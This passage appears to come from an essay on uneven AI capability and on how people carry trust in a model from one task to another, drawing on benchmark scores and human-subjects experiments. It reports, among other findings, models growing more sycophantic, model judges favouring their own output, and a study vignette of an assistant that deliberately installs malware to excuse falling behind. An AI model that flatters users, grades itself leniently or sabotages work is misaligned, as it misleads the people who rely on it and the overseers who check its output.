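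These figures are nearly useless for estimating ρ, the correlation between checkable and uncheckable work. If GPT-6.2 Astra also has an index score of 174, the correlation across the four models in the table is about 0.55. But with only four models, the true value could plausibly be anything from about −0.9 to almost 1.

### Near-perfect scores in mathematics

The clearest evidence of unevenness comes from comparing one model's results on different tasks. FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of original mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model solved about 5% of Tier 4 when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026, and that GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Fable 5 reached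 88%. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch in September that the model scored 97.6% on the revised version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench.

A month later the same model got 65% from Epoch's graders and failed every task.

The two percentages measure different things, however. FrontierMath gives full marks for each right answer, and a mathematician would be proud to solve a few of the problems. Epoch's rubric describes what an ordinary competent employee delivers, so a person in that job should score close to 100%. When each score is compared with how people would do, the gap is even wider than the one between 97.6% and 65%.

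The Remote Labor Index, another test with human graders, shows how much the scoring rule can affect results. Evaluators compare an AI's work on a freelance project with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a rate of 15.8% for Fable 5, the model that scored 88% on Tier 4.

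That sounds like a collapse, but a project usually fails if any important part of it is bad. Suppose a project has ten requirements and the model meets each of them 83% of the time. If the failures are independent, the model meets all ten in

$$0.83^{10}\approx 0.16$$

of projects, which is about the rate that Fable 5 achieved. The same arithmetic explains how Fable 5.2 could meet 82% of Epoch's rubric items without completing a single task. A model that gets most things right on every kind of work can look hopeless under a rule that demands everything at once.

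The arithmetic doesn't explain the whole difference, because hard mathematics is also all or nothing. A Tier 4 problem can take a long chain of steps, and one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, yet models complete those steps correctly almost every time. One likely reason is that a mathematical mistake tends to produce a contradiction that the model can notice and fix, while a cluttered graph or a badly chosen research question doesn't.

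### One ability or several

There is also good evidence that models have something like a general ability, and that a model that is better at mathematics will usually be better at other things. Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 13 points on Tier 4 and also had a higher rate on the Remote Labor Index, at 15.8% against 6.3%. When that index was released, the best agent managed only 2.5%, and the best Tier 4 scores were also low. In Epoch's October test, the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had trouble even with the clearly defined tasks, so the weaker models did worse at both kinds of work.

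The index is evidence of this, because one number per model can summarise dozens of benchmarks only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. In 2025, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, analysed benchmark scores statistically and found that general capability was the largest source of differences between models. The next largest was a pattern that Burnham nicknamed "Claudiness", which combines strength in long tasks with tools and relative weakness in vision and mathematics.

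GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score on the index was 6 points above its software score. In the same reading, its overall score was only 4 points above that of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. So if the two scales are comparable, the gap between its two skills was larger than the gain from one model to the next. But it was smaller than the 9-point difference between Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157 in early September, and its Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 in October.

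All this supports a high ρ across generations of models, so someone who replaces last year's model with this year's can reasonably expect better answers to almost everything, including legal and historical questions. Mathematics scores are much less useful for choosing among this month's leading models.

Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks consist mostly of questions that are easy to grade. Even a high correlation among benchmarks therefore shows how well skill carries over from one kind of gradable question to another, not how well it carries over to work that is hard to grade. The researchers add that developers sometimes train a model for the benchmark, like a high school student coached for the SAT. Such coaching can raise many scores together, which would look just like general ability in the statistics.

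In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes the related argument that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. The conversation also covers Clever Hans, a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out right answers with a hoof. A psychologist eventually worked out that the horse was reading small unintended movements by its questioners. Its excellent record didn't show how it would do with a questioner who didn't know the answer.

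Models can also be unreliable at tasks that are easy to check. Epoch also has models play Slay the Spire, a strategy card game where anyone can see whether the player has won. According to Mantell and Stewart, GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the basic difficulty but 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. A model may do badly at a checkable task if its developers haven't trained it much on that task or if the task is too hard for it.

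### Weaknesses that faded and three that grew

Any list of what models are bad at goes out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the original set-ups on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding they fitted a trend to the size of the effect and estimated how much was left by the end of that period. The measure is

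$$e=\frac{\text{effect in September 2026}}{\text{effect in the original paper}}$$

A finding has expired if e is 0.2 or less. For example, in 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited didn't exist. That finding expires once the fitted rate drops to 11%, a fifth of 55%.

Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had strengthened. The expired findings include miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in unusual number bases, overlooking facts in the middle of long documents, and abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They also include inventing references, which some models still do, though Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the rate is at or near zero in the most advanced models. The weakened findings include failures to combine two known facts, invented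 names of software packages, errors in niche subjects, and model judges' preference for longer answers.

Most findings had expired or clearly weakened within 15 months of publication. *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, reports that the findings that expired lasted about 16 months on average. Models' habit of reasoning too long about simple arithmetic disappeared fastest, six weeks after its discovery. A tendency to stereotype Black women as resilient lasted more than three years. Two years after publication, about 60% of the effects were still visible in new models, though many were weaker.

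The three that grew are that model judges favor their own output, that models praise something more when the user likes it, and that their "random" numbers aren't evenly spread. Epoch saw a matching bias when models preferred their own work to better work by people. The judges' bias is also a reason to distrust any comparison in which one model grades another of the same family.

Two findings about pleasing the user fit very well with the idea that checkable weaknesses disappear and uncheckable ones stay, though the list does not prove it. Models have mostly stopped giving up correct answers under pressure, where a developer can check the answer, but they have become more inclined to praise whatever the user likes, where no such check exists. Queen and Zou also describe the findings that persisted or grew as mostly matters of preference and judgement.

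The totals fit it less well. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy (flattering or giving in to the user) and deception had expired, about the same share as the five of nine on reasoning. Three of the ten findings about models as judges and reviewers (30%) persisted or grew, compared with 22% of all 50, a difference of about one finding. Uneven random numbers got worse, even though they are among the easiest faults to check.

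The study reveals little about weaknesses that nobody has managed to measure, because Queen and Zou could repeat only findings from experiments with a measurable effect. It does show that studies of older models are poor evidence about current ones. Turner's example is an April 2026 paper which found that doctoral students beat generative AI on life sciences exam questions. All of the AI's answers came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

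### The same question every day

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested chatbots on questions closer to what citizens ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) is the first report from its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark. The charity's fact checkers and data scientists put the same 22 questions about British life to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Some were simple and factual, and others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The team marked the answers by hand for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on democratic questions.

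Chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claim behind any of the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave an outdated figure or policy as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a model gave clearly inconsistent answers at different times, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

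A fact checker can establish the answers to most of these questions, so they test ordinary reliability more than judgement. The errors are hard for a user to catch. A statement that is true only in England sounds just as plausible to someone in Scotland, and last year's benefit rate looks like this year's. Full Fact's team could spot the errors because it had written benchmark answers beforehand.

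Asking every day also catches errors that a single test can miss. If a chatbot gets a question right on 90% of days and its mistakes fall at random, it will be wrong at least once in about half of all weeks. Someone who asks only once will probably get a correct answer, and can't tell from it that the chatbot sometimes gets the same question wrong.

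## An experiment on beliefs carried from one task to the next

Models that are more reliable at some tasks than others would do little harm if people noticed the differences and adjusted their trust to each task. Some of the first evidence on whether people do this comes from research on robots.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019), Soh, Xie and colleagues tested 32 people with two machines: a household robot that picked up objects and found its way around a mock apartment, and a self-driving car in virtual reality. People first rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the machine to do three tasks. They watched it succeed at two tasks or fail at both, then rated the original three again.

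After the household demonstrations, people gave similar tasks similar trust ratings. Their trust in a task differed from their trust in the one they had just watched by 0.28 points on average if both were of the same kind, such as picking up a bottle and picking up a can. The difference was 1.78 points if one task was picking things up and the other was moving around the apartment. These gaps between ratings show how alike people considered the tasks, but they don't measure how much trust changed.

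Soh and colleagues compared trust ratings before and after the demonstrations. Trust changed most for tasks of the same kind as the demonstration, and less for the other kind. The smaller change is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because they recorded only the size of each change and not its direction. Someone who answered 5 the first time and 4 the second for no particular reason counts as a full point of change, so the average could be zero only if everybody repeated their answers exactly.

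Task difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. After people saw the car succeed, their trust in it for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it for the task they had watched, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. Success at a hard task therefore led people to trust the car with easy ones much more than the reverse. If the same holds for language models, success at mathematics is a very good way to earn trust in other tasks, since most people would call an olympiad problem harder than a letter to a landlord. Economists have found something similar with AI. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people infer too much from an AI's success at tasks that humans find difficult.

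### One assistant, three tasks

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, studied a situation closer to using a chatbot, in which one assistant helps with several kinds of work. They recruited 240 American adults online. The assistant was simulated, and the researchers scripted its answers to control its accuracy.

Each person did three tasks of ten questions each, for 7,200 trials in all. One task was to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and the assistant got 30% of these right. (Random guessing would get about 50%.) Another was to plan a day's travel from a set of facts, where the assistant was right 60% of the time. The third was to answer everyday questions about photographs, where it was right 90% of the time. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

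Before each task, people estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. On every question they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer, without seeing its answer first. They then saw the assistant's answer, their own if they had given one, and the correct one, and they estimated the assistant's chances again. Biswas and colleagues therefore had a belief for each person at the end of one task and another at the start of the next. They related the two with a regression:

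$$b_{\text{start}} = a + \beta\, b_{\text{end}} + \text{task} + \text{position} + u_i$$

Here b_end is the person's last belief on the previous task and b_start is their first belief on the new one. The task and position terms allow for differences between the three tasks and between tasks done second and third, and u_i allows for person i being generally more or less optimistic than others. The coefficient β would be 0 if people started every task afresh and 1 if they carried their whole belief over.

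The estimate was 0.296. If one person finished the previous task believing that the assistant was right 80% of the time and another believed 50%, the regression predicts that the first will start the travel task with a belief about 9 percentage points higher (0.296 × 30). A simpler model without u_i gave an estimate of 0.43, or a difference of about 13 points.

People also had little idea which tasks would suit the assistant. It was three times as accurate on the photograph questions as on the grammar questions, but people with the same closing belief did not start with a higher belief for the photographs. In a version of the regression that controlled for AI literacy and a liking for hard thinking, their starting belief was about 2.5 points lower for the photographs than for the grammar questions, a difference small enough to be chance.

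### How much belief really carried over

A positive β can appear even if nobody carries anything over. Suppose Ann thinks all AI is right about 80% of the time, Bob thinks it is right about 40% of the time, and neither learns anything from the experiment. Ann's closing and starting beliefs will both be high and Bob's will both be low, so a regression across the two would show perfect carry-over. The term u_i is meant to absorb such differences, but it does so only partly, because the method assumes that a person's general optimism is unrelated to their closing belief. That assumption fails here because Ann is more optimistic than Bob and also has the higher closing belief.

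Biswas and colleagues also ran a stricter check, which compares each person only with themselves, and the carry-over almost disappeared.

| What the starting belief is compared with | Coefficient | Rise in starting belief for 30 more points |
|---|---|---|
| Closing belief, everyone pooled | 0.432 | 13 points |
| Closing belief, partly allowing for general optimism | 0.296 | 9 points |
| Closing belief, each person compared with themselves | 0.041 | 1 point |
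| Assistant's actual accuracy on the previous task | 0.088 | 3 points |

The figure of 0.041, reported in an appendix, is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper's main conclusion, that people carry expectations from one task to the next, is based on the larger figures.

The strict comparison probably understates carry-over, though. Each person moved to a new task only twice, so the comparison tests whether people whose closing belief rose from the first task to the second also had a higher starting belief on the third task than on the second. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high rating will probably also finish it with a fairly high one, then start the third at a more normal level. Their closing belief has risen and their starting belief has fallen, which hides some of the carry-over.

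The last row of the table is the most trustworthy because chance decided which task each person had just done, so optimists were no more likely than pessimists to have come from the photograph task. People who had just seen 90% accuracy started the next task with beliefs about 5 points higher than people who had just seen 30%, an effect nearly four times its standard error. When Biswas and colleagues put closing belief and actual accuracy into the same regression, accuracy added no predictive power, as one would expect if accuracy affects the next task by changing what people believe.

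The five-point effect is small relative to the 60-point difference in accuracy, but people's beliefs didn't move by the full 60 points. If closing beliefs differed by 20 to 30 points, between 18% and 26% of that difference carried over, which would put the true β a little below the published 0.296 but well above zero. This estimate is still uncertain because the assistant was always worst at grammar, so people may have marked it down for its mistakes or because ten grammar questions had put them in a bad mood.

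### Slow learning and small effects on reliance

Once a task had started, people learned from the assistant's results, but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule would recommend:

$$\text{Bayesian step}=\frac{f-m}{n_0+t}$$

In this formula, f is 1 if the assistant's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, m is the belief a Bayesian would have held just before that answer, and t is the number of answers seen so far on the task, counting the new one. The number n₀ is the strength of the person's starting belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Someone who starts at 60% with n₀ = 10 behaves as if they had already seen the assistant get 6 out of 10 right. If the assistant gets the first question right, their belief should rise by 0.4/11, or 3.6 points. Participants' beliefs moved about 52% as far, or 1.9 points in this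 example.

Biswas and colleagues calculated n₀ from participants' own predictions of what they would believe if the next answer turned out right or wrong. Participants' beliefs moved about half as far as those predictions implied. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, since errors in estimating n₀ tend to lower the measured rate. Only 3,430 of the changes met the strictest quality checks, but looser checks gave a similar rate, between 47% and 49%.

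A belief carried over from an earlier task lasts longer when people learn slowly. Suppose two people start a new task 9 points apart, each with n₀ = 10, and see the same ten answers, each followed by the correct one. Two Bayesians would end 4.5 points apart, while two people who update half as much would end nearly 7 points apart. If they instead asked a chatbot ten questions about how to treat an ageing parent, they would not see the correct answers, and the whole 9-point gap could remain.

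People who thought the assistant was more accurate also let it answer more often, and this link was strongest in the grammar task. In the basic model, a belief 30 points higher was associated with about 1.7 times the odds of handing over a question, the difference between a 50% chance and a 63% chance. After controlling for this belief, people who were more confident in their own ability let the assistant answer less often. These associations may not be causal, since people who like automation may both rate the assistant highly and use it a lot.

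Even at face value, the effect of carry-over on behaviour is small. If one person's belief is 30 points higher than another's after one task, it is about 9 points higher on the next. That raises a 50% chance of delegating to about 54%, or about four more questions in every 100. This is far from blind trust, but it could still matter a great deal across a billion users.

Participants who knew more about AI weren't more cautious at the start. Each extra point on an AI literacy questionnaire was associated with a starting belief in the assistant's accuracy 2.3 points higher, after allowing for general trust in automation. That trust had a larger effect, 7.3 points for each step on a five-point scale. The literacy result casts some doubt on the hope that teaching people about AI will prevent over-deference, but it doesn't show that the more literate participants were wrong. They may have known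 that real assistants usually do better than this one. They were also no more likely to let it answer once the researchers allowed for their beliefs about its accuracy.

### When carrying a belief over is rational

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, so users should "reset". This is right only if a system's skill at one task is no evidence of its skill at another. If abilities are correlated, the straight-line estimate from the discussion of track records applies, and its slope is ρ when the spreads are equal. A user who believed that ρ was 0.3 would carry over about 30% of what they had learned, which is almost exactly what the main regression found. Benchmark scores for models of different generations are correlated much more strongly than 0.3, so one could equally argue that participants carried over too little.

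The experiment's design implies a third rational value for β, −0.5. Participants who started with the photographs saw 90% accuracy, and their two remaining tasks averaged 45%. Those who started with grammar saw 30%, and their remaining tasks averaged 75%. Anyone who knew the design should therefore have lowered their expectations for the remaining tasks by half a point for each additional point of accuracy on the first. Participants couldn't have known this, so it wasn't irrational of them to miss it. But because the rational β could be 0, 0.3 or −0.5, depending on what one assumes participants know, this experiment can't show whether people carried over too much.

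Soh and colleagues had already built a model in which carry-over is rational. It describes each task by a list of numbers derived from the words for it, such as "pick and place a glass cup", and calculates how similar two tasks x and x′ are:

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-(x-x')^{\top}M\,(x-x')\big)$$

The similarity k is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as their descriptions become less alike. The matrix M, which the model learns from people's ratings, determines which differences count. When the robot succeeds at x, the model uses Bayes' rule to raise trust in x′ in proportion to k. This model and two others that use neural networks predicted people's trust in new tasks better than earlier models, which give each robot a single level of trust.

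So people can reason sensibly from one task to another and still go wrong, if the model isn't equally good at tasks they think are similar. Many users probably see a tax question as much like a mathematics problem, since both involve numbers. But a model may do the arithmetic perfectly and misread the exemption on which the answer depends.

The best evidence that people overestimate such correlations for AI comes from *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the real scores. The researchers had matched the AI's accuracy on each topic to that of the human partners, so the two kinds of partner had nearly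 the same strengths and weaknesses. Participants still expected the AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's.

Feedback didn't correct this. When the AI was weak, people lowered their estimates of it by similar amounts on all four topics, including video games and mathematics, where they had underrated it at first. After as many as 15 rounds of feedback, people still rated the accurate AI about 0.6 questions out of 12 above an equally accurate person. Kelly and colleagues call the expectation of a unified ability a "general intelligence" bias.

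However, the matching weakens the case for calling it a bias. Kelly and colleagues chose models separately for each topic to imitate the human scores, so the "AI system" was a combination of models. Participants who expected one system to have fairly even abilities might have been right about a real one. They were slow to notice that this system was different, but they weren't necessarily wrong to begin with that expectation. The models also date from before 2023, and none could hold the kind of conversation people now have with chatbots.

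Some people do distinguish between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used one AI agent for five everyday jobs and rated their trust in it after each. Trust averaged 3.10 out of 5 after the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the email, and between 3.80 and 3.95 after the other four jobs. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate trust for each task. They suggest that the belief carry-over found by Biswas and colleagues may apply to judgements of an agent's competence, while people decide separately how much freedom to give it.

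Four of the five trust scores were similar, and the low one came when the agent did something that the students couldn't undo. A student can check a payment deadline found in a folder, whereas recommending one of three internships calls for judgement about what the student wants. The internship recommendation received the highest trust score, 3.95, against 3.90 for the deadline. The students apparently didn't withdraw trust when the answer was harder to check, though with 20 participants and an easy set of internship offers this is only a hint.

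A pilot study in *Rel-A.I* (2024), a project on how people rely on language models, points slightly the other way. When a model introduced its answer with a mild phrase such as "I think", people relied on it 58.0% of the time for accounting and 51.8% for both law and trivia. People may therefore already trust a model's legal answers slightly less than its calculations. The pilot didn't vary what people had seen the model do beforehand, so it measured their general expectations, not the transfer of trust.

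### From one AI to another

Judgements also spread between different AI systems, though the evidence is mostly about failure. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, gave people news stories that blamed a mistake in public benefits on either an algorithm or a human official, then asked how likely an algorithm or official in another state was to err. After a story about disability benefits in Arkansas, people rated the likelihood of an error in Kentucky at 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Knowing more about AI made no difference, but the gap disappeared when people read that the systems were unlike one another. Biswas and colleagues summarise *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) as finding that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double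 Standard*, studied bad behaviour instead of error, using a story about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. This worsened participants' opinion of chatbot assistants in general, and of human assistants by a similar amount. When Manoli and colleagues gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs and all humans, only the opinion of AIs suffered.

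If a success raises trust in other AI systems the way a failure lowers it, a person who reads that one company's model has proved a famous theorem might trust another company's chatbot more. None of these three studies tested that, and success may well have a weaker effect than failure. They do suggest that many people think of AI as a single kind of thing, which would also make it easier for trust to move between tasks. The spread of distrust after a failure also works against over-deference, since a story about a chatbot inventing court cases could make people doubt its arithmetic.

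### The experiment nobody seems to have run

A direct test would randomly assign some participants to see a model succeed at mathematics or code, then measure how much all participants rely on it for law, history, policy or questions of value. A search of research preprints found no such experiment, but one may exist elsewhere, perhaps in a psychology journal.

The study by Biswas and colleagues comes closest to testing this transfer, but all three of its tasks had definite answers. Even the travel-planning questions each had a single correct itinerary, built by the researchers. Participants also saw the right answer after every trial, so they knew they would soon find out how well the assistant was doing. Their first belief on each new task came before any feedback on that task, so it resembles the position of someone about to ask a chatbot a legal question for the first time. The study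 did not test what happens to that belief over months of legal questions whose answers nobody checks. Biswas and colleagues say they needed the feedback to separate learning about the assistant from uncertainty about the task, and they leave tasks with unverifiable answers to future work.

The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to design. One group could watch a model solve difficult math problems while a proof checker confirms each solution, and another could spend the same time reading about the model without learning how well it performs. Both groups would then get a legal memo from the model with a serious error that the researchers know about but the participants have no practical way to find. The difference between the groups in how many people act on the memo would directly measure the effect of seeing the confirmed solutions. Giving a third group a memo without the error would show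 whether people had become less discerning or more willing to accept anything.

The experiment would need to be large. If the demonstration raised people's belief in the model's mathematics by 30 points, and the carry-over and its effect on reliance were the same as in the study by Biswas and colleagues, about four more people in every hundred would act on the memo. If each person made only one decision, detecting that difference reliably would take around 2,400 people per group, ten times the total number in that study. Giving each person several memos would reduce the number needed.

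Researchers can't plant a known error in an answer to a question of value, such as whether to forgive a brother. They could only measure how far people's opinions moved towards the model's answer after they saw its proofs.

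## An experiment on guessing where a model will succeed

Chatbot users often have to guess from one answer how well the chatbot would handle a different question, because they rarely see repeated trials of a task before deciding whether to rely on the answers. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected almost 19,000 of these guesses to study which answers change people's beliefs about a model, and whether those beliefs lead people to give it questions it can answer.

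### The human generalization function

Each participant saw a question x and estimated the chance that a language model would get it right. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, x′, and could revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues call the rule behind the revised estimate the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), where b is a belief between 0 and 1 and f is the model. The change in belief is

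$$\Delta(x\mid x',f)=b(x\mid x',f)-b(x\mid f)$$

where b(x | f) is the first estimate. If someone gives a model a 60% chance on a question about metabolism, then lowers it to 45% after seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, Δ is −0.15.

The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, which cover school subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. The survey didn't name any particular model, so the answers reflect what people thought of language models in general.

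In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people left their estimate unchanged. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. They also used BERT as their model of human generalization. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT could tell which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the model being judged had got x′ right.

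### Which answers change people's minds

The unchanged estimates are evidence against the simplest worry about trust transfer, that any success raises trust in everything. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe the pattern as inference from mathematics to physics but not to literature. On this evidence, a correct proof should do little to raise trust in a model's answers about history. But each judgement followed a single answer, and Vafa and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of many answers add up.

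People revised their beliefs more often after errors than after successes. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a person would revise their belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. This difference isn't necessarily a bias. By Bayes' rule, someone who expects a model to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier answers, should lower that belief by 6.4 points after an error but raise it by only 2.7 points after a success. People could easily leave the smaller change out of a survey answer.

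This asymmetry protects people from deferring too much to a model when they can see its errors. In law or history they often can't, so they seldom see the evidence that would change their minds the most.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a much smaller comparison of guesses about models and guesses about people. They used 585 pairs of questions from two tasks, high school chemistry and logic puzzles, and collected answers from 15 people as well as from models. The more confident participants were that a person would get the next question right, the more often that person did. For models, the link between confidence and success was much less clear. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) presents this as a general finding, which is too strong for two tasks. Participants didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model, so they must have judged both in the same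 way, and that way of judging fitted people better.

### How a better model can do worse

The accuracy that users get depends on which questions they hand over as well as on the model. If t is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h(x | f) is the share of the questions given to model f that are question x, then the accuracy is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

A better model raises t, but it also changes h, because people give more questions to a model that has impressed them. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with arithmetic and calculus, and invented numbers make their example concrete.

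Suppose a user has 100 questions: 40 on arithmetic, 20 on single-variable calculus and 40 on multivariable calculus. A small model can do only the arithmetic. A large model can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus but always fails at single-variable calculus. The user tries both models on a multivariable problem. The small model fails, so the user gives it only the arithmetic. The large model succeeds, so the user assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, which is easier, and gives it all 100 questions.

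| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions handed over | 40 | 100 |
| Right answers | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 20 |
| Net value if an error costs 1 | 40 | 60 |
| Net value if an error costs 9 | 40 | −100 |

Each right answer earns 1 point. The large model does at least as well as the small one on every question, but it is the worse choice if an error loses more than 2 points. Someone who uses a model only when at least 90% sure of the answer is implicitly setting the penalty for an error at 9 points. The user's inference would have been sound for a person, since hardly anyone learns multivariable calculus without learning single-variable calculus.

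Vafa and colleagues then looked for this effect in eight real models. Nobody in this part of the study chose which questions to hand over. The researchers put benchmark questions to the models and used BERT to estimate what people would believe. They scored each case as

$$y\,b+\alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't, b is the estimated belief, and α is the cost of an error. They rescaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 represents a user who hands over any question with a better than 50% chance of a right answer, and an α of 99 a user who wants to be 99% sure.

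| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models for users who needed to be 50% or 90% sure, and the worst for those who needed to be 99% sure. All eight are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest.

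The reversal was also weak evidence at the time. GPT-4 and Alpaca differ by 0.013 in the last column, on a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so the gap may be partly due to chance. The score at that setting depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. The scores imply that people would have given a little over 60% to the questions each model failed, and someone who requires 99% would not use a model for a question they rated at 60%.

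The measure also penalises good models even when users hold no false beliefs. Someone who knows only that a model is right 80% of the time will put its chance of being right at 80% on every question, including those it gets wrong, and will score about 0.22 at the strictest setting. With a model that is right 40% of the time, an equally well-calibrated person will score about 0.60. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse when people use it, but these scores don't show that this happens often.

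### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey with 2026 models, though several later studies test parts of it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology and then use them. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and about 28% of the time when asked whether something was an example, a task where random guessing would fail 50% of the time. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme.

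People who can define a concept can usually use it. This is why exams work for people, and why a good definition from a model misleads them into expecting that it can use the concept too. Newer models may well avoid these particular failures, as they do many others.

Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the misplaced guesses to human projection, their term for assuming that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They asked 222 people to predict a person's answers to school mathematics problems and 911 people to predict the answers of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time. People expected both to do worse on problems that many humans fail, though the expected decline was about half as steep for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's actual success was unrelated to how hard the problems were for humans.

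In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. The AI solved 66% of both the easy and the hard problems, while people solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When it was presented as a "black box", only 15% did. Making the AI look less like a person reduced over-deference, though the experiment covered only mathematics and had about 58 people in each group.

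*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of projection. Its 577 participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. Those who had seen it fail at simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, against $0.25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

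Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if the pattern is easy to see. It was easy to see in this experiment, but it is much harder to see in a chatbot that answers questions about everything. Errors on simple diagrams did lower people's general expectations of AI slightly more.

People also project themselves onto AI when there is no right answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants predicted the choices GPT-4o would make on a person's behalf. On average, they overestimated how closely its choices matched people's.

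### Telling users how accurate a model is

One possible remedy is to publish the model's accuracy. In the diagram experiment, participants saw a summary after the ten examples that included the percentage of errors. They bid $0.27 on average after one error in ten, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants cared only about the money, their bids imply that they put the chance of success at about 54%, 48% and 42%. The displayed accuracy fell by 40 points across these cases, but the implied chance fell by only 12 points. Bids may also have been low because participants had to write the instructions themselves. Everyone saw the summary, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the percentage itself helped.

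Even if people fully believe an accuracy figure, they may not know whether to trust a particular answer. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use well if its reliability varies between questions in ways that users can't see. Suppose a model is right on 90% of tenancy questions but fails whenever the law has recently changed. A tenant who knows only that the model is 90% accurate can't tell whether it will fail on their question. More detailed figures might help, but in the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, people who saw the AI's real scores still didn't fully learn its strengths and weaknesses.

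### Doubts, explanations and reminders

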